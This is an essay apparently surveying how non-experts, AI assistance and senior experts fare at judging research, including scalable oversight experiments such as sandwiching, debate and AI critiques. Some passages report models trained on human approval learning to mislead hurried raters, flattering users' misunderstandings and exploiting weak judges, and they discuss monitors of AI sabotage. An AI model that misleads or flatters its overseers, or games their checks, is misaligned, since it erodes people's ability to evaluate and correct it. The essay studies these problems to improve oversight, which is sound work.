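Suppose a verdict depends on 20 questions and a junior rater answers each correctly 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

With a weakest-link rule, a sound paper passes only if the junior raises no false alarm, so 64 per cent of sound papers fail. A paper with one real fault passes only if the junior misses it and raises no false alarm elsewhere, which happens about 2 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.95¹⁹). The rule therefore has high sensitivity but low specificity, even though the individual answers are accurate. Ought's results fit this pattern. Its judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims, as one would expect if they passed each sound step about 81 per cent of the time.

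The table compares some ways to improve on 36 per cent, assuming for now that the senior is always right.

| Arrangement | Junior answers per paper | Senior answers per paper | Chance that all 20 final answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One junior per question | 20 | 0 | 36% |
| The same, and a senior rechecks 5 answers at random | 20 | 5 | 46% |
| Three juniors per question, majority decides | 60 | 0 | 86% |
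| Two juniors per question, a senior settles disagreements | 40 | 1.9 | 95% |
| One junior per question, a senior rechecks every reported fault | 20 | 1 for a sound paper, 1.9 for a paper with one fault | 100% for a sound paper, 95% for a paper with one fault |

Random spot checks are a poor way to correct the evaluation of an individual paper, because most of the answers a senior rechecks are already right. The same senior time is better spent on answers where juniors reported a fault or disagreed, since those are more likely to be wrong. The majority vote would need just 42 junior answers if the third junior answered only when the first two disagreed.

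Shared mistakes reduce these gains. Suppose that on 2 per cent of questions every junior gives the same wrong answer, perhaps because the question is misleading, and that the rest of the 5 per cent error rate is independent. The majority vote then gets all 20 answers right about 63 per cent of the time instead of 86. When a senior settles disagreements instead, the success rate falls from 95 per cent to about 66, because the senior never sees the questions on which the juniors agree on a wrong answer.

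Random rechecks can reveal errors that no junior has flagged, but many are needed. If a senior rechecks 100 randomly chosen answers across many papers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range). At that rate, all 20 answers on a paper would be right only 54 per cent of the time.

### What falls between the parts

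This arithmetic assumes that the 20 questions cover everything that could be wrong with the paper. In the earlier detector example, the code runs, the statistics are correct, and the test data contain no copies of the training examples. But the researchers wrote all the prompts for the deceptive models from one template and those for the honest models from another, and the detector learned to recognise the template. The paper's conclusion is wrong, even though the junior who checked the data was right that both sets of prompts were clean, and the one who checked the code was right that the detector worked as described.

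A control, such as giving honest models the prompts written for deceptive ones, would have exposed the problem. A junior would notice the missing control only if the list included it or they knew what such an experiment should include. The paper may also address the wrong question. If a goal that researchers deliberately train into a model is easier to detect than one that a model develops by itself, even a flawless experiment could reveal little about the danger that motivated it. The senior is supposed to catch this, but may need to read the methods closely, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

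Juniors could read the whole paper even if they answer questions about only one part, which would help with faults that involve more than one part. An open question about what is missing would let them report their doubts. Both changes take more junior time, which is cheaper than senior time, but they also make the task more like an ordinary review. The juniors at the software conference studied by Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reviewed whole papers alongside regular reviewers, so their good ratings do not show how well they would have done with only a part.

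### Who writes the questions

The rubrics were the most time-consuming part of building PaperBench. Each took several weeks from first reading to final approval, including several full days of an expert's work, and one of the original paper's authors helped write it. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

As with CONSORT, the time spent writing questions is easier to justify when people reuse them. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, tested a different approach to replication using some of the existing PaperBench rubrics and the same o3-mini judge, so it needed no new rubrics. Suppose a list of questions takes a senior 40 hours to write and reduces the senior's work on each paper from four hours to one. The list saves time overall from the 14th paper. If it were written for a single paper that needed only one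 review, writing it would take ten times as long as the senior's own review.

Reusing a list of questions also gives authors time to learn them. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) argues that checks built into review "stop being neutral diagnostics and become policy levers". Some of the resulting changes are welcome, such as researchers keeping complete logs because they know a junior will ask for them. But authors can also focus on what the list covers and neglect the rest, and seniors would then have to spend more time revising the list.

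## How well do non-experts judge difficult work with AI help?

An organiser can give raters an AI model to consult instead of splitting a paper into smaller, easier questions. This is hard to test in peer review because nobody knows all the faults in a real paper. Most of the evidence comes instead from research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. These studies mostly use questions with known answers. In an early experiment, people working with a model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did without help. In later experiments, people with AI help have often done no better than the model alone, and sometimes much worse.

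### Sandwiching

Many of these experiments follow a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The model's ability at some task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts, and the non-experts try to reproduce the experts' judgements with the model's help. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had been trained on a vast amount of text about illness but tended to write like a random internet user. People with no medical training would try to get good advice out of it, and doctors would score the result.

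Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should contribute nothing before the scoring, not even data, because the exercise is practice for supervising models that no expert can check. She hoped that methods that work across several skill levels and subjects would keep working once models surpassed the best experts. The same commenter pointed out that people have faced this problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows no contract law has to rely on a lawyer, and one who knows it usually gets a much better contract. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to a similar case, in which users can neither fully describe the software they want nor check the result.

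A sandwiching experiment needs separate scores for the non-experts alone, the model alone and the two together, each measured against the experts' answers. If the combined score is no higher than the non-experts' score, the model has not helped. If it is no higher than the model's score, the non-experts have not helped, and an organiser could save money by using the model's answers alone.

If a person and a model score higher together than either does alone, that still doesn't prove the person can tell when the model is wrong. Suppose a person answering two-option questions knows 20 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest, scoring 60 per cent on average. The model is right 75 per cent of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the pair scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80 per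 cent, without the person checking any of the model's answers. The pair's advantage over the model shrinks as models learn the things that people know.

### Conversations with a model

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version of the experiment at Anthropic, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used multiple-choice questions, so answers could be checked against a key instead of by experts. One set, MMLU, consists of exam questions, many on specialist subjects. The other, QuALITY, tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. In both sets, they could ask the model anything. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

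| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One participant alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One participant with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four participants with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants using the model beat the model's own best score by about ten points on both question sets. But each set had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each, who had scored 84 and 89 per cent without help. The exclusion makes sense because someone who beats the model isn't a non-expert at the task, but it also removes the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which wouldn't happen when overseeing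 real work. They seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 per cent on average between the first and second halves.

In their notes, participants said that on exam questions they asked the model for individual facts before asking for the answer, or reset the chat and put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. They still accepted some false claims. On the exam questions where the group's vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 per cent, it was right only 81 per cent of the time.

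In a later reanalysis in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the model about an exam question were less likely to answer it correctly. The researchers suggest that people may have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, as in the example above. This explanation fits the stories less well, because participants there could look for the evidence themselves. Participants may also have had longer conversations because the questions were harder, so the finding doesn't prove that cross-examining the model was useless.

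Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on subjects that few of them would know: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 71 per cent after the conversation, but the model alone was right 75 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by copying all its answers.

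Participants sometimes overruled the model correctly. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which a participant chose the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. In 20 of them, the model had changed its answer. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's responses or used information from them to work out the right answer. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

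The participants in that study had spent only about seven minutes on each question, so Recchia and colleagues gave the next group more time. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Their final answers were right 74 per cent of the time. Those who also received a list of suggested research questions from GPT-4 scored 73 per cent, as did ten people who searched the web without any AI help. Two of those ten scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 freelancers.

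Doing the research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A freelancer who confirmed one claim in the explanation may have taken that as support for the conclusion. This is another reason to have raters record their own judgement before they see the AI's.

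### Critiques of summaries and code

A non-expert who discusses the work with a model has to think of the right questions. The model can instead supply a critique that lists claimed faults, and checking these is often easier than finding them.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Paid raters found about 50 per cent more flaws with these critiques than without them. Other people had written some of the summaries to mislead, and raters with critiques found the intended flaw 50 per cent more often. Most of the flaws that assisted raters listed came directly from the model. The critiques therefore helped the raters, but showing that the raters improved on the model would require a comparison with the model's own list of flaws.

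Saunders and colleagues also tested whether models could explain the faults in an answer as well as they could tell good answers from bad ones. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities narrowed as models grew. A model may therefore have information about a fault that its critique doesn't give the rater.

OpenAI later tried the same approach on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors then reviewed the code, typically spending 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these reviewers did, even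 though the first group had chosen the bugs partly to escape an AI critic.

These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they did not know some of the specialised code libraries. They add that some people could surely beat the models. Contractors preferred the AI critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time on naturally occurring errors, a smaller advantage than on planted bugs.

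CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. McAleese and colleagues tested human-model teams by giving reviewers a form prefilled with CriticGPT's comments, which the reviewers could keep, edit, delete or add to. The teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer false ones. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second contractor preferred the team's critique to an unassisted person's more than 60 per cent of the time.

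The reviewers often deleted comments but added their own less often. They therefore mainly removed false alarms, which raises specificity but not sensitivity. This saves time if the next reader is an expensive senior. But these reviewers could read the code and often run it. A rater who cannot do that may delete real faults along with the invented ones, or keep everything.

### Debate

A critique gives the rater one side of the case. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one, so the honest side tends to win even when the judge couldn't have found the flaw alone. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. A judge who always believes the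 consultant therefore scores 50 per cent.

Results have been mixed, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates about the QuALITY stories did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) had debaters who had read a story argue before judges who had not, and the judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar set-up, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more capable consultants made them less accurate.

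Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weak language models as the judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what the judges lacked. In the successful story experiments, the judge could not see the story. An ordinary adult can answer most of the questions after reading it, so the debaters mainly had to bring the right passages to the judge's attention. The software marked quotations that matched the hidden text exactly, so a debater could not pass off an invented one. If one side quoted selectively, the other could quote the next sentence. Parrish's judges had not read the stories properly either, but their debates were so short that each side had little chance to answer the other.

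A judge who has all the information but lacks skill is harder to help. If one debater claims that the fourth step of a proof fails and the other insists that it holds, quoting the step doesn't help a judge who cannot follow it. A junior rater who has the whole paper is closer to this position. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying the answers.

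Carro and colleagues tested debate on people who lacked knowledge of the topic. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, argued both sides. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules), and neither debater had a hidden text to quote. The study included 507 people in five conditions, and Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic, to see whether debate corrected it.

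Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards, a statistically significant gain. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. These figures overstate the support for debate. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so random guessing would have raised its score by nearly nine points but would not have raised the consultancy group's. The debate group's percentages are also consistent with a group of 92 judges, for which 57.6 per cent is not reliably better than guessing. By a rough calculation, the difference between the two groups' final scores could be due to chance too.

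Combining judges' votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped judges and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also gave some indication of accuracy. Judges in the debate and discussion groups were right 61 per cent of the time overall, but 75 per cent of the time in the 28 per cent of judgements made with the most confidence. An organiser could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert, though a quarter of the accepted ones would still be wrong.

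Ordinary consultancy is also an easy method to beat, because it assigns the model a wrong answer half the time, which nobody does outside an experiment. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would give anyway, so a judge who always defers does as well as the model. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. Their own participants were more accurate on questions the model got wrong if they had first read its arguments for both options. But participants scored 73 per cent overall with those arguments and 69 per cent without them, both below the model's 75 per cent.

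### When models train on human approval

In all these experiments, the model stayed the same while people judged it. But a model trained on human ratings can learn to exploit the raters' consistent errors, much as models exploit a weak automated grader.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested how well people judge answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people are likely to rate highly. People had between three and ten minutes to decide whether the model's answer was correct, on either a question about a story from the QuALITY dataset or a programming problem. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems.

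The model was rewarded for raters' approval, without any instruction to deceive them, and convincing a hurried rater was evidently easier to learn than solving the problem. Raters with more time might have caught more of the errors, but a rater who has to produce thousands of ratings won't have much time for each. An organiser who trains a model on people's ratings should therefore retest the raters on the model's new answers.

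A model can also mislead raters by agreeing with them. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues found that the model accepted their corrections, which helped when they were right, but also went along with their misunderstandings. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of such flattery, argues that novices are particularly vulnerable because they have trouble asking good questions, finding the relevant parts of an answer and checking whether it is true.

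Debate might make this kind of training safer, since an opposing model can win by exposing a misleading answer. Carro and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that training with debate leads to less reward exploitation than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite an experiment in which debate training improved a model's mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge, a weaker language model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a comparison of four kinds of oversight contest. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between overseer and model, but all four succeeded less often as the model became stronger.

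### Do people still add anything?

Whether people improve on a model depends largely on which is more accurate alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI and to lose when the AI was more accurate. Bowman's participants were about as accurate as the model on exam questions when it answered directly, but today's non-experts are usually far less accurate than the model.

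Carro and colleagues also gave the questions from their human study to language models. Without induced beliefs, the leading companies' models were right 85 to 93 per cent of the time before reading a debate. Human judges were right 58 per cent of the time after a debate, or 65 per cent with weighted voting. The gap is partly because the study chose people who held false beliefs, and the models were just as easy to mislead. When instructed to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13 per cent of the time before the debate and 8 per cent after it. But someone who only wanted correct answers to these questions would have done better to ask a model with no induced belief than to have people judge a debate.

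An earlier debate study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a smaller gap. Language models imitated judges with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and assessed claims about Covid-19. With debate, the models were right 78.5 per cent of the time and the matching human judges 70.1 per cent.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compares novices using language models with experts and with models working alone. On a virology test, the assisted novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222, so the help worked by the usual standard of matching experts. On a molecular biology test, the assisted novices scored 0.253, below both the experts (0.325) and the models alone (0.492). They also scored below the models on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks (0.422 versus 0.605). Presumably, the novices either failed to get the models' best answers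 or overruled them.

The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, on which the assisted novices scored 0.278, while the best model alone scored 0.211 and the average model 0.107. The study suggests that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured, open-ended tasks. That would be encouraging for research evaluation, but extra time and repeated attempts could also have helped the novices. Choosing an answer to an exam question is also a much narrower task than judging a paper.

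When no answer key exists, researchers have to compare a model's judgements with experts', and the results vary a lot. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and language models judged the same pairs of answers to doctors' questions. They generally agreed on which AI tool was best but differed on the rest of the ranking. The average correlation with the specialists' rankings was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8, and −0.067 when several models were pooled. The models' judgements also showed more extreme differences between the tools than the specialists' did.

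GPT-5.5 came closer to expert opinion on AI-written research reports in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). Five experts judged each of ten pairs of reports, and GPT-5.5 agreed with 68 per cent of their individual judgements (95 per cent interval 54 to 80), more often than two experts agreed with each other. It matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs, though ten is a small sample. Neither comparison included novices judging the same work with a model's help, so neither shows whether adding a junior rater would move the verdict closer to the experts' or further away.

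## Does seniority track good judgement in a field without settled methods?

The sandwiching design treats the experts' answers as correct. That is reasonable for medical questions, because doctors find out what happens to their patients. No alignment researcher has yet seen whether a method can control a system more capable than its makers, so it is unclear how much a long career in the field improves judgement of such methods. Psychologists have studied when experience makes people better judges, and a few researchers have compared forecasts by junior and senior scientists with what happened.

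### When experience produces good judgement

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. They had expected to disagree, since Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled people such as fire commanders, and Kahneman had spent much of his documenting mistakes. But they agreed on two conditions. The setting must be regular enough that what happens next can be reliably predicted from what the expert can observe, and the expert must have long practice in that setting with quick, unambiguous feedback.

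Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, and a few of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition, and Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Tetlock (2005) in which highly experienced experts made no better forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

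Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they studied different professions. He found evidence of real skill among astronomers, mathematicians, livestock judges and chess masters, and poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and college admissions officers. People tend to judge better when what they are judging stays the same, the task repeats and feedback is available. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at checking what customers owe a company but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule.

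Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but a rater can also reason slowly, rerun an analysis or look up an earlier paper. Their conditions therefore matter most for judgements that nobody can check in these ways, such as whether a line of research is promising.

### The conditions in alignment research

Some patterns in alignment research are stable. Any model looks better than it is when its test data overlap with its training data, and someone who has seen this happen twenty times will probably look for it sooner. Knowledge about which methods work may not last as long. A training method that fails on one generation of models may succeed on the next, and new generations arrive every few months.

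How quickly researchers get feedback on their predictions depends on the question. They can find out within days whether a lie detector built for one model works on another, but they can't test whether it would catch a far more capable system trying to evade it until such a system exists.

Kahneman and Klein describe finance professionals and intelligence analysts who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but only sparse, late and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Success at short-term judgements can make them overconfident about long-term ones. A senior alignment researcher with a good record of predicting experiments could similarly become too confident about which research programme will matter in ten years.

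Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He felt these patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Senior researchers who advise funders could similarly confirm their own opinions. If they consider an approach hopeless, few people will get money to work on it, and its lack of results will seem to prove them right.

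Researchers also get few chances to practise their judgement. A researcher who finishes two projects a year and closely follows ten others will have seen 120 outcomes after a decade, which may be enough to learn how experiments go wrong. But they will have seen hardly any research programmes run long enough for everyone to know whether the work made advanced AI safer.

Experience may still help with problems that are only partly structured. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts* describes an experiment testing whether experts' lead over novices is largest on moderately structured problems and smallest at both extremes. On a moderately ill-structured problem, the experts used fewer but more informative pieces of evidence than the novices, made more accurate judgements, and agreed more closely with one another. If the same pattern holds in alignment, seniors would have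 little advantage in checking a table against a log, which any careful person can do, or in predicting the state of AI in 2040, which may be impossible. Their advantage would be largest on questions such as whether an experiment includes the right control.

In some fields a fixed formula can replace expert intuition, but building one requires a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of success, and nobody has either for the long-term value of alignment research. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat professionals in 63 studies, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because a person may judge the same case differently on different days.

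### Forecasts scored by rank

The most detailed comparison by rank comes from behavioural economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) paid nearly 10,000 people on an online job site to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers scored a point for each pair of presses, and each saw one of 18 versions of the instructions. Some versions offered a few cents for every 100 points, while others promised money to charity or just asked people to try hard. Forecasters saw the average scores for three versions and predicted the averages for the other 15.

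The forecasters included 208 academics (mostly economists and psychologists) and 147 economics PhD students, as well as undergraduates, business students and online workers. The table shows how far off their forecasts were, in points, and how well they ranked the versions. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation to the true order.

| Forecasters | Average error, one person | Error of the group's average forecast | Rank correlation, one person | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
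|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Business students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

The average academic was off by about 9 per cent, against actual scores that averaged 1,941 points. Random guesses between 1,500 and 2,200 would have been off by 224 points. The PhD students predicted the scores as accurately as the academics and ranked the treatments slightly better. The online workers had much larger errors because many guessed too low for every treatment, but this hardly affected their rankings. The academics had no advantage in predicting which of several treatments would work best.

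Full and associate professors made slightly worse forecasts than assistant professors. Full professors' errors were 16 points larger than assistant professors', and associate professors' were 24 points larger. After adjustment for citations, field and experience with the job site, these gaps shrank to 11 and 18 points, and both could be due to chance. The least-cited third or so of the academics had the smallest errors, though citations made no clear difference after adjustment. Having written a paper on the topic of a particular version didn't help either. Senior academics had not rushed the survey, and adjusting for effort barely changed the results.

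The academics also wrongly expected the 15 most-cited people among them to be more accurate than the rest, and PhD students to be less accurate. This matters for alignment research because organisers often choose senior raters on the recommendation of colleagues.

A single trial question predicted accuracy much better than rank did. Forecasters predicted the score for a version that paid 4 cents per 100 points, and could estimate it from the 1-cent and 10-cent results they had already seen. Students who came 100 points closer on that version were about 24 points closer on the others. DellaVigna and Pope combined this with measures of effort and confidence to pick the most promising fifth of the students. Averages of 20 forecasts were off by 76 points for these students, compared with 101 for academics. The same method did not find a better group among the academics.

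Averaging forecasts helped even without selecting forecasters. The average forecast of five PhD students was off by about 113 points, a third less than the typical professor's forecast. The average forecast of five academics was equally accurate, so the gain came from combining forecasts.

DellaVigna and Pope caution that academics might have an edge where institutional details matter, or where people have more than a few minutes to think. All 15 forecasts also concerned one artificial task, and the groups might rank differently on another. Still, the study is a fair test of whether a longer career makes someone better at predicting experiments in their own field, and the results provide no evidence that it does.

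*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) describes BrainBench, a test built from 200 neuroscience abstracts published in 2023. Each abstract was paired with a version in which the main result had been changed, for example by replacing "increases" with "decreases", and the person or model had to pick the real one. The 171 human participants ranged from students to faculty and had worked in neuroscience for ten years on average. They were right 63.4 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Counting only the fifth of answers from people who rated themselves most expert on each abstract raised accuracy to 66.2 per cent.

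BrainBench included people at every career stage, but it collected too few answers to detect small differences between them. The doctoral students gave 300 answers and the faculty 256, so by a rough calculation a gap of up to eight percentage points between the two groups could easily be chance.

The language models, some of them small even by 2023 standards, scored 81.4 per cent on average. Each model's choice was the version of the abstract that it predicted better. Luo and colleagues looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. The models tended to have difficulty with the same abstracts, but these were mostly not the ones that people found hard. People could therefore still contribute, and Luo and colleagues report that combining human and model judgements beat either alone. The follow-up study, *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments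 for superior decision-making*, used a set of abstracts on which the models' lead was smaller, because a very large lead can leave people with nothing to add.

Confidence predicted accuracy better in these studies than Kahneman and Klein's warnings would suggest. People taking BrainBench were right more often when they felt surer. DellaVigna and Pope found the same pattern among PhD students, business students and online workers, but a much weaker one among academics. An organiser could therefore give some extra weight to a junior's confident forecast of a result, though this may not work for questions the junior has never had feedback on.

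Researchers can also predict which published results will replicate. DellaVigna and Pope cite two studies, Dreber et al. (2015) and Camerer et al. (2016), in which scientists' bets and survey answers correlated with whether psychology and economics experiments replicated. But those studies mainly examined the combined forecasts of many people, so they don't show whether senior researchers were more accurate than junior ones.

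### What seniors may know that juniors don't

The best argument for senior raters is that they remember what did not work. Researchers rarely publish failures, so a junior who searches the literature may think an idea is new when three groups have already tried it and given up. A language model that learned from the same papers may make the same mistake. The senior's memory is most valuable when it includes the reason for the failure. An idea that failed because its logic was faulty will probably fail again, but the senior may wrongly dismiss one that failed because the models of 2021 were too weak.

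Seniors may also notice that a result answers the wrong question. Suppose a paper reports that a monitor catches 95 per cent of a model's sabotage attempts by reading its written reasoning. A junior might confirm that figure, while a senior might notice that the researchers told the model to write out its plans, so the experiment doesn't show how well the monitor would do against a model that doesn't. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise unusual cases as a mark of real expertise.

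People can sometimes confirm an insight they could not have had. According to Kahneman and Klein, weaker chess grandmasters could see that a move by Fischer or Kasparov was good once someone led them through it, even though they would not have found it. Juniors might likewise be able to check a senior's objection and apply it to later papers. An organiser could then ask a few seniors for objections instead of having them read everything. However, chess players can test a move by playing on, and no equivalent test yet exists for an objection about how a future AI system would behave.

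### Why rank may mislead

Alignment is a *pre-paradigmatic* field: its researchers do not yet agree on its central problems, methods or standards of success. Someone whose reputation rests on ten years of work on one approach will find it harder than a newcomer to conclude that the approach was a mistake. The insiders in Li's study of medical grants were better informed but also biased. Such bias matters most when a rater compares papers from rival schools, which will happen often in alignment.

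Junior raters may share their supervisor's attachment to particular ideas, and may depend on that supervisor for their next job. But they have less to lose than senior experts by changing their minds, and an organiser can more easily find several juniors with different backgrounds.

Rank is also less informative in a field with no clear measure of success. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that some researchers identify experts by credentials or reputation, although expertise should lead to better performance that others can observe repeatedly. Kahneman and Klein accept colleagues' opinions as a guide only when there is evidence that those opinions reflect real success. Fire crews have such evidence because they can see whose fires spread. Alignment researchers can see whose experiments others can replicate, which is good evidence of technical skill, but it is harder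 to see who has chosen the right problems. A reputation for choosing the right problems may mostly show that other researchers found that person's arguments convincing.

Alignment researchers have given reasons both to trust and to doubt senior judgement, though they weren't mainly debating rank. Carlsmith worries about a shortage of experts, which would matter little if everyone's feedback were equally good. But Bowkis and colleagues warn of systematic errors, which could affect seniors too, since experience won't correct an error that no result ever exposes. These concerns are compatible, because seniors may be the best judges available and still not be very good.

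### Predicting a result and choosing the question

The forecasting studies cover only part of what a senior rater does. DellaVigna and Pope asked people how many points the workers would score, but not whether key-pressing was worth studying. Luo and colleagues used only experiments that a journal had already chosen to publish. Someone could do very well on both tests and still be bad at choosing which experiment to run next.

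Predicting results and choosing experiments are related skills, because a team learns little from an experiment if everyone already knows how it will turn out. Suppose a test takes two weeks, and a bad result would save the team 20 weeks of work on a method that was going to fail. If the chance of a bad result is 5 per cent, the test saves one week on average and isn't worth running. If the chance is 40 per cent, it saves eight weeks and is worth running. A good forecaster, junior or senior, can help the team judge which estimate is closer.

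But the calculation assumes that the method would be worth 20 weeks of work if the test went well. That depends on which dangers advanced AI will pose and whether this method would reduce them. None of these studies tested anyone's ability to judge such questions, so the finding that professors forecast no better than students is weak evidence that students can choose research problems equally well, and no evidence that professors choose them well.

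Alignment organisations could at least improve feedback on predictions of experimental results, which they can score. AI agents now run experiments for a few dollars an hour, so a junior could write down a prediction in the morning and often see the result by evening. Several hundred such predictions would provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, and would show who predicts well, whatever their rank. The organisations would still need other evidence before trusting the best forecasters to decide which questions matter, because expertise at one task often doesn't carry over to another.

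## How can a substitute be tested when senior experts disagree?

Organisers can score a forecast against what happens, but they can check most judgements of research only against the opinions of senior experts. If two seniors would rate the same paper differently, a junior who disagrees with one of them may be wrong or may agree with the other. Organisers therefore need to know how much seniors disagree with each other before deciding how closely a substitute should match them.

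### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS ran this check in 2014, when its programme chairs sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and again on a larger scale in 2021. The table combines results from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The kappa values are calculated from the papers' counts.

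| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
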